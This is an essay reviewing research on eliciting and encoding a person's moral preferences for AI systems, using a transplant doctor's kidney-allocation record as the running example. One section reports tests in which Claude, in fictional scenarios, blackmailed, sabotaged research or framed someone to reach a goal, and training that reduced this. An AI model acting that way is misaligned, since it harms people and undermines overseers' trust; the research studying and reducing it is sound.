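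A wish to signal virtue may also influence hypothetical answers more than acts, as Bostyn and colleagues suggested. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2026) weakens one version of this concern, that people tell researchers what they want to hear. In one of its experiments, 752 people judged a case of harmful research on animals. The researchers tried to push about two thirds of them towards one judgement or the other, left the rest alone, and found no evidence that the pressure worked. But people who don't try to please a researcher may still want to look good to others or to themselves.

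The best argument for following what people say rather than what they do is that someone who hands a decision to a system is instructing it, not predicting their own behaviour. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), commenting on the mouse study, called most people "moral backseat drivers" because they will rarely, if ever, face a real trolley problem but readily judge those who do. A person who tells a hospital's software how to allocate kidneys is in a similar position. What they would do under stress, with 20 seconds to decide, may be a poor guide to what they think the software should do. Their acts may also reflect a bias they reject, as Moral Machine users' choices did when they favoured high-status people.

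Neither argument justifies always following what people say or always following what they do. Suppose a transplant doctor says in a survey that past drinking should not count against a patient, but her last 50 recommendations ranked drinkers below otherwise similar patients. She may be prejudiced against drinkers, or she may have noticed signs of poor health missing from the hospital's data and ranked those patients lower because they had less to gain from a transplant. A system that follows her survey answer may ignore a medical reason she considers important, while one that follows her rankings may apply a prejudice to every future patient.

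The designer can show her the pattern and ask what explains it. If she is appalled, the system should ignore drinking. If she says that those patients were sicker, the record should include their health and still ignore drinking. Either answer changes the record in a way that neither the survey nor the 50 recommendations could have justified alone.

Her explanation might be an excuse, since people may defend what they have already done. To reduce this risk, the designer could first show her two new patients for whom her words and her past recommendations lead to different choices, without telling her which leads to which. After she chooses and gives her reasons, the designer can reveal the conflict and ask whether she stands by those reasons.

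## How much recorded detail a system can use

After the doctor settles what her record should say about drinking, the hospital's software still has to act on it. If the software relies on a language model, extra detail helps only if the model picks out what matters for the current patient and changes its answer accordingly. In recent experiments, models often did better with a few relevant facts about a person than with a full description.

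### Getting a record into a language model

The simplest way to use recorded preferences is to put them in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. A prompt can hold written principles with all their exceptions, but the model has to interpret them each time.

Activation steering changes a language model's internal state while it writes. Each layer of the model represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers run the model on pairs of answers, one that expresses a value such as caring and one that doesn't, and calculate the typical difference between the two lists. Adding this difference while the model writes a new answer pushes the answer towards caring. A designer can make the push stronger or weaker, but can't easily add exceptions.

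Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, which changes the numerical weights it learned earlier. A version called LoRA uses less computing power. It leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Fine-tuning can teach complicated behaviour, but it usually needs more examples than one person would want to supply.

### All 19 values or only the relevant ones

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared these methods. From 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item value questionnaire, they selected 152 with very different profiles. They also had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict. In one, the person asking has won a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but has older neighbours who rely on them for medicine deliveries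 and a sister who needs help with newborn twins.

In one condition, the prompt described all 19 of the person's values, sorted into five bands from "strongly prioritize" to "much lower priority". In another, it included only the values that mattered most for the question. To choose these, a language model rated each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and software multiplied each rating by the person's centred score for that value.

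Suppose Ana, whose value profile appeared earlier, asks whether to report a friend who broke a safety rule at work. The model rates benevolence and conformity as fully relevant, universalism as partly relevant and power as irrelevant. Ana's centred scores are +1.50 for benevolence, −0.50 for conformity and +1.33 for universalism. Multiplied by relevance, they become +1.50, −0.50 and +0.67. The resulting prompt has the model prioritise benevolence and universalism over conformity, and omits power.

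The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value. The match in the table is the correlation between the ranking based on those ratings and the person's own ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4o rated the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Match with the person's priorities | Quality of reasoning |
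|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.38 | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuning and selected values in the prompt | 0.52 | 3.4 |

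Demographic details were almost useless, and the selected values worked better than the full profile. The same was true of Qwen3-8B (0.54 with selected values, 0.40 with the full profile) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.35 and 0.21). With Qwen, the full profile also lowered reasoning quality from 4.1 to 2.9, while the selected values lowered it only to 3.5. Activation steering had a similar limit, as steering towards more than two values at once tended to weaken the effect of each and make the writing less coherent.

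An answer to the residency question shows how extra detail can get in the way. The person asking gave low priority to "face", one of the 19 values, which means protecting one's public image. Given the full profile, the model wrote that staying at home would favour "face-to-face relationships", which it called a lower priority for this person. It seems to have misread "face", which had little to do with the question. It still recommended taking the residency, as did the model with only the selected values, so a better match doesn't always change the advice.

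Much of the advantage came from telling the model what to rank lower. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed that instruction in a smaller test, the match fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with the full profile. Naming only someone's top two relevant values was therefore roughly as useful as describing all 19.

The short prompt can also overstate a preference, because it describes the person as someone who "STRONGLY values" each selected value, whatever its score. Ben's universalism is only 0.13 above his average, but if it were among his top two relevant values, the short prompt would describe it as strongly valued, while the full profile would describe it as near average. A second measure, which accounts for how much a person cares about each value, also favoured the short prompts on average, but that doesn't rule out errors for people with flat profiles like Ben's.

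The evaluation probably favoured the short prompts somewhat, because the same relevance ratings determined which values went into the prompt and which counted towards the match. It also relied heavily on language models, which wrote the scenarios, rated the values and graded the answers. In a check with human raters, 51 readers rated the targeted values slightly higher when the model had the short prompt than when it had no profile, by 0.19 points on a six-point scale. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at 0.48.

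Readers also rated the reasoning higher than GPT-4o did. For answers from the fine-tuned model with selected values, readers gave 3.9 out of 5 and GPT-4o gave 3.4. Neither study asked people whether they would endorse the advice, and an answer can emphasise someone's values in the right order but still recommend something they would reject.

The results were worse for people with certain priorities. With Gemini and the selected values, the match was 0.42 for people who cared most about universal concern for others and 0.26 for those who cared most about dominance. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that models already lean towards kindness and caution, so values that fit this tendency are easier to express. An equally accurate record might therefore have less effect for a person whose ethics differ more from the model's defaults.

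Other evidence suggests that long lists of values are hard for models to follow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) told each model to follow a ranking of 16 values based on its stated preferences. This often made the models' choices match the ranking less well. The paper cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues, in which similar instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. The two sets contained different values, so length may not explain the whole difference.

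All these results may depend on how capable the model is. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested models that are small or inexpensive by current standards, and a stronger one might find the relevant values in a long profile without help.

### Fine distinctions, a few at a time

A short prompt can still draw on a detailed set of values. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 judgements from other users. They extracted 3,783 descriptions of values from users' reasons and models' answers, then grouped them into 60 values such as honesty, child welfare and self-care.

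The researchers asked a language model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. Each prompt contained a different value profile, made up of a few values that people often mentioned when discussing that topic. The researchers compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of the model's answers that called it acceptable. If 55% of people call something acceptable and the model always does, the gap is 45 percentage points.

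The profiles reduced the average gap to 8 points. The best method without them, which pooled answers from several models, had a gap of 22. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. Profiles built in the same way from six broad moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, brought no improvement.

This suggests that specific values guide a model better than broad ones, but it doesn't show that they help it act for a particular person. Russo and colleagues aimed to reproduce the spread of opinion among thousands of people. If a model gives the same verdict every time, varying its prompts will bring its answers closer to those of a divided public, and 60 values allow more variety than six. They also estimated how common each value was from all the human reasons in the dataset, so the profiles may do worse on new dilemmas than they did in this test.

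### Stopping after eight questions

If a model can use only part of a profile, a designer might not need to ask so many questions. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which questions to ask and when to stop. One reason the paper gives for not relying on prompts is that a model can perform close to chance even with a structured moral profile. It cites *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025), whose dataset combines people's choices in moral dilemmas with their moral and cultural profiles.

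VISTA converts a person's survey answers into 32 numbers and estimates how uncertain each one is. A small neural network then turns these numbers into a steering direction for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues trained and tested the system on 5,652 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, who each answered about 130 questions on topics such as religion, politics and ethics.

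VISTA chooses its questions by active learning, asking the one that should reveal most about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the best remaining question should reveal less than a set fraction of what the first question was expected to reveal. For example, if the first question has an expected value of 0.20 and the fraction is one tenth, VISTA stops once every remaining question has an expected value below 0.02. A person whose answers quickly form a clear pattern may therefore face fewer questions than someone whose answers are harder to interpret.

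On average, VISTA stopped after 8.1 of 131 available questions and kept 94% of the gain in accuracy from a person's full history, so most of the remaining questions added little. One question provided 44% of the gain, and two provided 70%. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, was too coarse. It never reached more than 42% of the gain under any of its stopping thresholds.

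The 94% figure is a share of the gain from using the full history, not an accuracy rate. Based on the comparison with the standard test, that gain is only about three percentage points. In a separate test with people's full histories, the steered model predicted 64.9% of held-out answers, compared with 63.3% when the researchers steered it with the average respondent's profile.

The language model also lost much of the information in the record. Without a language model, the part of VISTA that infers people's values predicted 78.9% of the same survey answers correctly. Even with no information about the individual, it got 72.7% right. The steered language model did worse than both. Asking more questions would not have closed that gap. A stronger language model or a better way of giving it the record might have, but Xu and colleagues tested only one model.

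Knowing the person helped less on the other survey, PrimeX. VISTA used 18 beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe or dangerous, to predict 858 Americans' opinions on medicine, science and risk. The value-inference part alone was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% without information about the individual. When VISTA had a wider choice of questions, it stopped after a quarter of them and kept 62.5% of the gain.

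A small average gain can hide larger changes in both directions. On PrimeX, steering raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when a person disagreed with the majority, but lowered it by almost four when they agreed. Even with steering, the model predicted only 24% of minority opinions correctly. A personal record matters most in these cases, because a system without one could only predict the majority opinion.

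Eight questions can replace a long survey partly because people's opinions tend to go together. Someone's answers about religion may help predict their views on divorce. This works less well for a person with an unusual combination of views, and VISTA might stop too early because it relies on the usual pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest checking how well each person's answers fit the patterns in the population and asking more questions of people whose answers fit poorly. They also acknowledge that predicting survey answers doesn't show how well the system would handle concrete dilemmas.

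When Xu and colleagues asked the model for written opinions, putting someone's beliefs in the prompt caused another problem. The model repeated the person's beliefs about the world in 78% of its texts, sometimes answering a policy question by claiming that everything happens for a reason. With VISTA, it repeated them in fewer than 1%. The information in the prompt was accurate, but the model used background beliefs as arguments.

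### Values that fade during a conversation

These experiments mostly tested single answers, but a system may have to follow a record through a long conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards one side of a value conflict, either self-direction against security or universalism against power. Another model played a user who argued for the same side or the opposite one in a ten-turn conversation.

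Before any steering, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. It made little difference whether the user or the steering was on that side.

The effect could also disappear quickly. In one condition, the researchers told Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. On a scale where zero is neutral, the model's lean towards self-direction fell from 2.1 on the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 on the second, and stayed there. Testing only the first answer would have made the steering look very effective. Automatically reminding the model when it drifted did not reliably fix this.

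Activation steering resisted this drift better but sometimes made the text unusable. When the researchers used it to push Llama-3.1-8B towards security, the average coherence score fell from 93 out of 100 to about 28, and the model began repeating itself. Pushing the model towards self-direction left the score close to 90, so a designer who tested only self-direction would miss the failure.

Real users may be less persistent than a model instructed to argue for a value. The researchers also inferred the lean from the models' internal states, using a method that matched human value labels only moderately well. Some drift may be desirable, since a person talking to their own system can change their mind. But a hospital's software shouldn't gradually abandon the doctor's record because a patient's relative keeps objecting.

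### Checking what the system does with the record

One way to check a system is to ask which values it puts first, then see whether its choices agree. Mahajan and colleagues did this with 24 language models, though they tested the models' own values, not a user's record. The models compared 16 values in pairs in the abstract, then chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values from each set of answers and measured how well the two rankings matched.

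The match depended heavily on whether the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference". When they had to take a side on both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match varied widely between models. When they could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions only, it generally rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. When they could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

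The explanation is that the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. For the abstract questions, this removed weak preferences and kept the stronger ones. But some models answered most dilemmas neutrally, so few choices remained. If a model says "depends" in 2,900 of the 3,000 dilemmas, for example, only 100 are left for ranking 16 values. Those values form 120 pairs, so many pairs have no dilemma.

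A low match in this test therefore doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values. The hospital's software might favour parents in clear cases and refer close cases to a doctor, as its record requires. An audit would miss those referrals if it forced the software to choose or discarded neutral answers. It could avoid this by reporting how often the software declined to choose, separately from its agreement with the record in the remaining cases.

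The answer scale can distort an audit too. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six language models a Norwegian moral questionnaire. Reversing the numbers on the scale roughly halved two models' measured distance from the average Norwegian. A third model's chance of passing the attention check was 99% with the original scale and 30% with the reversed one, which suggests it was responding more to the position of the numbers than to their meaning.

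Some models that failed the attention check still had average scores close to human averages, because they chose similar answers to every question. A simple form of activation steering also flattened moral profiles when the researchers tried to change particular scores. A designer who looked only at averages could mistake a system that ignores the record for one that follows a moderate person's ethics.

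A model's short answers may also be a poor guide to its longer ones. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values implied by models' short decisions in everyday dilemmas with those in their longer written arguments. The correlation was weak for all five families of small models they studied. They inferred values from the chosen action in short answers and from the order of the arguments in long ones, so some of the mismatch may come from this difference in method. Still, if the hospital's software will write explanations for doctors, testing it only on choices between patients would leave much of its behaviour unchecked.

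### Training on cases and training on reasons

A designer may want to fine-tune a system on the cases where it failed the audit. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried this with its own models. The tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

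The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar cases in which it behaved well, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When they changed the training answers so that more of them explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A larger set of such cases, with about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), reduced it to about 1%.

Training on only 3 million tokens of a quite different kind achieved the same result. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, explaining its reasons in line with Anthropic's constitution. In the tests, Claude faced the dilemma itself. Training on cases like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better than the others in an older version of those audits.

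The datasets probably differed in more than the quality of their reasons. To produce the advice examples, Claude reviewed each answer against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of the tests. The format alone clearly doesn't explain the result, but the experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of giving better answers in general.

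The training also concerned a developer's values rather than one user's. Anthropic could generate millions of words of examples from a long document it had written and could revise. A person who has answered 40 questions has supplied far less material, and a model that writes reasons on their behalf may attribute convictions to them that they don't hold.

Even so, one person's reasons can still extend their choices to new cases, as written principles do. If the doctor's record says that past conduct should not count against a patient but current health should, the system can apply what she decided about drinkers to a smoker. She may never have considered smokers, though, so the designer should show her a smoker's case before the system decides a real one.

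## Choosing a level of detail and testing it

The designer could show the doctor many cases besides the smoker, but the doctor has time for only some of them. A sensible designer would start from the decisions the software will make, ask the doctor only what those decisions require, and keep extra detail only when a test supports it. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

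### Start from the decisions

The designer should first list the decisions the system will face, how often each comes up, and how bad a mistake would be. A hospital could go through last year's kidney offers and note which patients were close competitors and how they differed. If close competitors almost never differ in how much they drank, a precise weight on drinking will change almost no decisions. If parents often compete with childless patients who would gain more years, the designer should ask several questions about that trade-off. The list should also cover concerns about the year as a whole, such as each district's share of kidneys. To check the list, the designer can compile it from eleven months of offers and compare it with the twelfth. If that month includes conflicts that aren't on the list, the list is too short.

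The questions should be as specific as the decisions, because general values predict particular acts poorly. People should see descriptions of patients when the decision is between patients, give a number out of 100 when it is a district's share, and use a toggle to rule out a factor that must never count. Flanigan and Si propose combining formats through priority-aware learning. People first state their priorities in text or in answers to structured questions, and the system then uses those priorities to interpret their comparisons. If the doctor has already written that both districts should get equal shares, the designer won't try to infer that priority from her choices between single patients.

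A question is probably too coarse if the doctor keeps asking for missing facts, such as the children's ages, or keeps answering "it depends". It may be too fine if she sets every slider to a round number and can't say what would be wrong with a slightly different number.

### Repeat, reword and allow "undecided"

A designer has to ask some questions twice to learn whether the doctor would give the same answer again. These should include hard questions, since almost everyone answers easy ones consistently. Keswani and colleagues tested 17 candidate pairs on 67 people and chose six to repeat, ranging from near agreement to wide disagreement, because people also change their own answers more often on pairs that divide opinion. A designer can run a similar pilot before questioning the doctor.

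The designer should repeat other questions in different words, such as years lost instead of years gained. Exact repeats provide the baseline. Someone with a flip rate of 15% will give different answers to an identical question about 25% of the time. If her answers differ 40% of the time when the wording changes, the wording probably accounts for the extra 15 points. Six reworded questions are too few to measure this effect for one person, because each changed answer moves the rate by 17 points. The designer can measure it across a group instead and drop any wording that shifts many people's answers.

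Every comparison should also let people say they are undecided. This keeps weak leanings from becoming rules, and it made learning faster in simulations. If people could choose separately between "either patient would be fine", "I can't decide" and "draw lots", the designer would know how the system should handle such cases. The undecided option has failed if the doctor uses it for nearly everything, or for a pair in which one patient is better off on every feature she cares about. She may be avoiding the task or objecting to ranking patients at all, and the designer should ask which.

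### What inconsistent answers can support

Flips limit how accurate any preference model can be. Suppose the doctor gives her usual answer 85% of the time on every question, and her flips are random. The best possible model always predicts her usual answer, and it will match 85% of her fresh answers. Two of her own answers to the same question agree less often than that:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, or 74.5%

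A model that matches 84% of this doctor's answers is therefore almost as accurate as possible, and adding detail to explain the other 16% would only fit noise. If a model appears to beat the ceiling, the test questions may have been easier than the repeated ones, or the model may have been tested on the same pairs used to build it.

Flips also limit how much detail a set of answers can hold. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is what a perfectly reliable yes/no answer provides when both answers were equally likely. If someone flips at random with probability *f*, the most that one answer can provide is

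1 + *f* log₂ *f* + (1 − *f*) log₂ (1 − *f*)

At a flip rate of 20% this comes to 0.28 bits, so 60 answers carry at most about 17 bits.

| Flip rate | Best possible match with fresh answers | Two answers agree | Most information in 60 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90.5% | 43 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 32 bits |
| 15% | 85% | 74.5% | 23 bits |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 17 bits |

Suppose the designer wants weights for eight patient features. One feature, such as years of life gained, can serve as the unit, which leaves seven ratios to estimate. Placing each ratio at one of ten levels gives 10 million possible combinations, and identifying the right one takes about 23 bits. At a flip rate of 20%, 60 answers can't provide that much information, however well the designer chooses the questions. Five levels per ratio would take about 16 bits, which is barely possible in theory but unlikely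 in practice because real questions are never perfectly chosen. Asking about fewer features, or settling for "matters a lot", "matters a little" and "doesn't matter", would suit the data better.

These calculations depend on several assumptions. The measured flip rates of 6% to 20% come from pairs that researchers mostly designed to be hard, and a hospital's ordinary cases may be easier. If 60% of cases had a flip rate of 2% and the rest had 15%, the ceiling would rise to about 93%. The ceiling also assumes that flips are unpredictable. If the doctor's views change steadily as she learns, a model that accounts for the date could exceed it. The information limit applies to yes/no answers and assumes the designer starts with no idea which weights are likely. An "undecided" option can add information. So can knowing which opinions usually go together, which is partly why adaptive surveys can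 stop early.

### Compare a coarse model with a fine one

The designer should next fit two models to the same answers. The coarse one might be a weighted sum of the three or four features the doctor cares about most, while the fine one might use all eight and add thresholds and interactions. If the fine model includes the coarse one, it can always fit the answers used to build it at least as well, so only held-out answers provide a fair comparison. If a pair appears twice, both copies should go into the same set, either the one used to build the models or the one used to test them.

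One person's answers rarely settle the comparison. With 60 held-out answers and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 60) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

With 60 held-out answers, a measured accuracy of 85% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 76% to 94%, and a two-point difference is too small to tell two models apart. Testing both models on the same answers helps only a little. Suppose they make different predictions for six of the 60 pairs, and the finer-grained model is right on four of those. It leads by 3.3 points, but if both models were equally likely to be right on each of the six, it would still get at least four about a third of the time. If the models disagree on 10% of pairs, detecting a two-point difference takes roughly 1,000 held-out answers. Participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues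 took about 22 minutes to answer 60 comparisons, so 1,000 would take more than six hours.

Pooling answers from many people is one way around this. A hundred doctors who each supply 60 held-out answers could show which model works better for doctors in general. The designer could then use that model by default and make exceptions for individuals when there is strong evidence that a different model works better for them.

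Asking one doctor only about pairs on which the two models disagree also makes each of her answers more informative. In the example, about 100 such pairs would provide as much evidence as 1,000 random ones. The advantage will be smaller if the pairs are mostly close calls, where she changes her answer more often. The results show only which model is better when they disagree, not how accurate either one is overall.

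Average accuracy can also hide rare but serious mistakes, so the designer should compare the models' worst errors by searching the list of likely decisions for cases where one model strongly favours patient A and the other favours patient B. If the doctor immediately rejects one model's choice and explains why, her reason justifies an extra rule even if the rule wouldn't noticeably change average accuracy.

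Otherwise, the designer should add detail only while agreement with held-out answers keeps rising. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) modelled each participant's views on who should receive donations from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. The models used features such as travel time, local poverty and the size of the organisation. Adding squared features and combinations of features lowered accuracy on held-out answers, and each increase in complexity lowered it further. With seven features, a weighted sum has seven weights. Adding squares and pairwise combinations brings the total to 35, and going up to fourth powers brings it to 329. Participants answered 40 to 50 comparisons at first, and some later answered another 50 to 100.

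One extra distinction did improve accuracy. Some participants treated common donations, such as bread, differently from less common ones, such as meat. Using a separate model for each type of donation worked better for these people than using one model for both, even though each separate model had only about half the data.

The same project shows how this stopping rule can discard a real preference. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a weighted sum can't represent. A model with squared features captured this better but was slightly less accurate overall, because it had more weights to estimate. Asking people directly whether they favour medium-sized organisations would record the preference without adding a squared term for every other feature.

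### Let people compare the rule with their own

After fitting a model, the designer should show the person what it would do. Lee and colleagues did this more thoroughly than most. Their 23 participants included donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's staff, and 15 completed every stage. Participants first chose between pairs of organisations, and software learned a model from their choices. In a separate session, they wrote their own rule by assigning points to each feature, tried it on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen then compared more pairs to update the learned model.

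Before the final session, participants answered 50 new comparisons. The researchers then presented the two models as graphs labelled only X and Y. They showed how each model had scored the two organisations in every new comparison where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 participants said the learned model represented their beliefs better, and five chose the rule they had written.

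Among the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of the new answers and the written rules matched 78%. The test favoured the learned models because it used the same format as their training questions. Many participants had also updated their learned model after writing their rule, so the model reflected their latest thinking. Participants saw how well each model predicted their answers before they chose, which may have influenced their choice.

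The averages hide large differences between volunteers. For one volunteer, the learned model matched only 56% of the new answers, barely better than a coin toss, while the volunteer's own rule matched 80%. A designer who used learned models for everyone because they were better on average would have served this person badly.

People who preferred the learned model often said it balanced the features with more nuance. Most of those who preferred their own rule said it handled the important features better and left out unimportant ones, whereas the learned model had picked up patterns they rejected, such as giving more weight to larger organisations. But one participant, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rule because he thought policy should come from principles rather than decisions about single cases, even though his rule matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched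 90%. If the standard is what a person endorses on reflection, his choice should override the learned model's higher score.

The two formats also made people think differently. A staff member who matched donations with recipients focused on practical matters such as travel time when she compared organisations, but her written rule put more weight on poverty and income. She liked the written rule as an ideal but chose the learned model, because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Another participant had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. These participants needed both formats to find the disagreements between their choices and their rules, and to resolve them.

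### Check that the person is really correcting the model

Later systems show people a language model's guesses about how they make their judgments. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had 21 people judge whether a simulated apple-picker behaved respectfully and nine people judge driverless-car dilemmas. After each person had commented on some examples, the system presented guesses about which features they were using and suggested others they might consider. The person responded to both, then answered a question about the case with the least certain prediction. The reflective conversation improved accuracy by 9% to 12% over a version without it.

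The participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, so part of the gain may come from the system changing their views and then predicting the changed views. The record should therefore show which considerations the person raised and which the system suggested.

A persuasive explanation can also make people abandon an accurate answer. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with a bot for up to several weeks. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-item value questionnaire. Its predictions matched people's own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the one based on the model's predictions.

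Some errors arose because the model took a participant's not mentioning a topic as evidence that he didn't value it. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading this explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. Another participant rated being wealthy 5, but the model gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. He laughed at the reasoning, which shows why it helps to display the evidence along with the score.

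The corrections sometimes went the other way. One participant realised that she had misread some of the questionnaire. Another had rated caring for nature highly, but thought the model's low rating was fair because she did little about it. So a mismatch can come from either the person or the model, as Yun and colleagues found. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), which inferred people's communication styles from workplace text, also found that people revised their ratings of themselves after inspecting linked evidence. That study didn't cover ethics, but a similar side-by-side display could work for a moral record.

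To keep the model from influencing the doctor, the designer should ask for her answer before showing her the model's, and show her the model's choice before its explanation. If she never mentioned a topic, the record should mark her view on it as unknown. The designer should also show her the rule's overall results, such as how many of last year's kidneys would have gone to parents, because a weight that looks reasonable may produce a pattern she rejects.

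If she approves everything, she may not be checking carefully. The designer can test this by including a rule with one important weight reversed, seeing whether she objects, and telling her about the test afterwards. The altered rule has to be plausible but clearly different. In Yun and colleagues' experiment, people rated answers based on random values halfway up the scale, often because the answers sounded agreeable, but rated answers designed to oppose their views much lower.

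### Decide when the system must ask

The last step is to decide which cases the system should refer to a person. It should ask when the coarse and fine models disagree, when the case lies outside the range of the survey, when two written principles conflict and the record gives no order of priority, or when the model is too unsure of what the person would choose.

How sure is sure enough depends on the cost of a mistake. If *p* is the chance that the doctor would choose the patient the model favours, the system should ask when

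(1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong choice > cost of asking

If a wrong choice is ten times as bad as interrupting her, the system should ask whenever *p* is below 90%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this means asking her about every pair whose scores differ by less than about 2.2. If a wrong choice is 100 times as bad, the system should ask whenever *p* is below 99%, which corresponds to a difference of less than about 4.6. Choosing this threshold carefully may therefore matter more than settling the exact weights.

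Asking also has limits. If the doctor has already given inconsistent answers on similar cases, another answer may be little better than random. It would be more honest to follow a tie-breaking rule she approved in advance, such as a lottery or time on the waiting list. A driverless car about to crash can't ask anyone, so it always needs such a rule.

The designer should keep testing the threshold after the system is in use. When the model gives a 90% chance that the doctor would choose a patient, she should choose that patient about 90% of the time. To check this, the system must send her a random sample of the confident cases along with the doubtful ones, or she would never see a confident mistake. The threshold is too strict if referrals pile up and she starts approving them without reading, and too loose if she keeps rejecting choices in the random sample.

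People may also know things that aren't in any record. 412 Food Rescue's tool ranked recipients but left the final decision to a member of staff, and nearly all participants liked that. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that someone at a particular organisation loves peaches and makes peach pies.

### Match the format to the decision

The right mix of formats depends on the stakes, the number of decisions and how much time the person can give. The times in the table are rough estimates, based partly on how long people took in the studies. The recommendations are judgements, and no experiment has compared them directly.

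| Stakes | Decisions | Person's time | Suitable format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Few kinds, easy to reverse | Under 5 minutes | A few toggles that the person can change at any time |
| Low | Many kinds, such as everyday advice | 5–15 minutes | A value questionnaire and a few written principles, with only the relevant parts used for each request |
| High | A handful in total | Time to discuss each one | No preference model; ask about each real case and record the reasons |
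| High | Many similar cases | About 30 minutes | Toggles for forbidden factors, 40–60 comparisons with "undecided", a weighted sum, and referral of close calls |
| High | Many similar cases | Several hours over a few weeks | The same, plus repeated and reworded questions, written exceptions, a coarse and a fine model, and a review of the resulting rule |
| High | Too fast for the system to ask | An hour or more in advance | Toggles for forbidden factors, vignettes for the main conflicts, a choice between whole policies, and an approved rule for ties |
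| High | Concerned with overall results, such as shares between districts | 15–30 minutes | Direct questions about totals, or comparisons of policy outcomes, before any questions about individuals |
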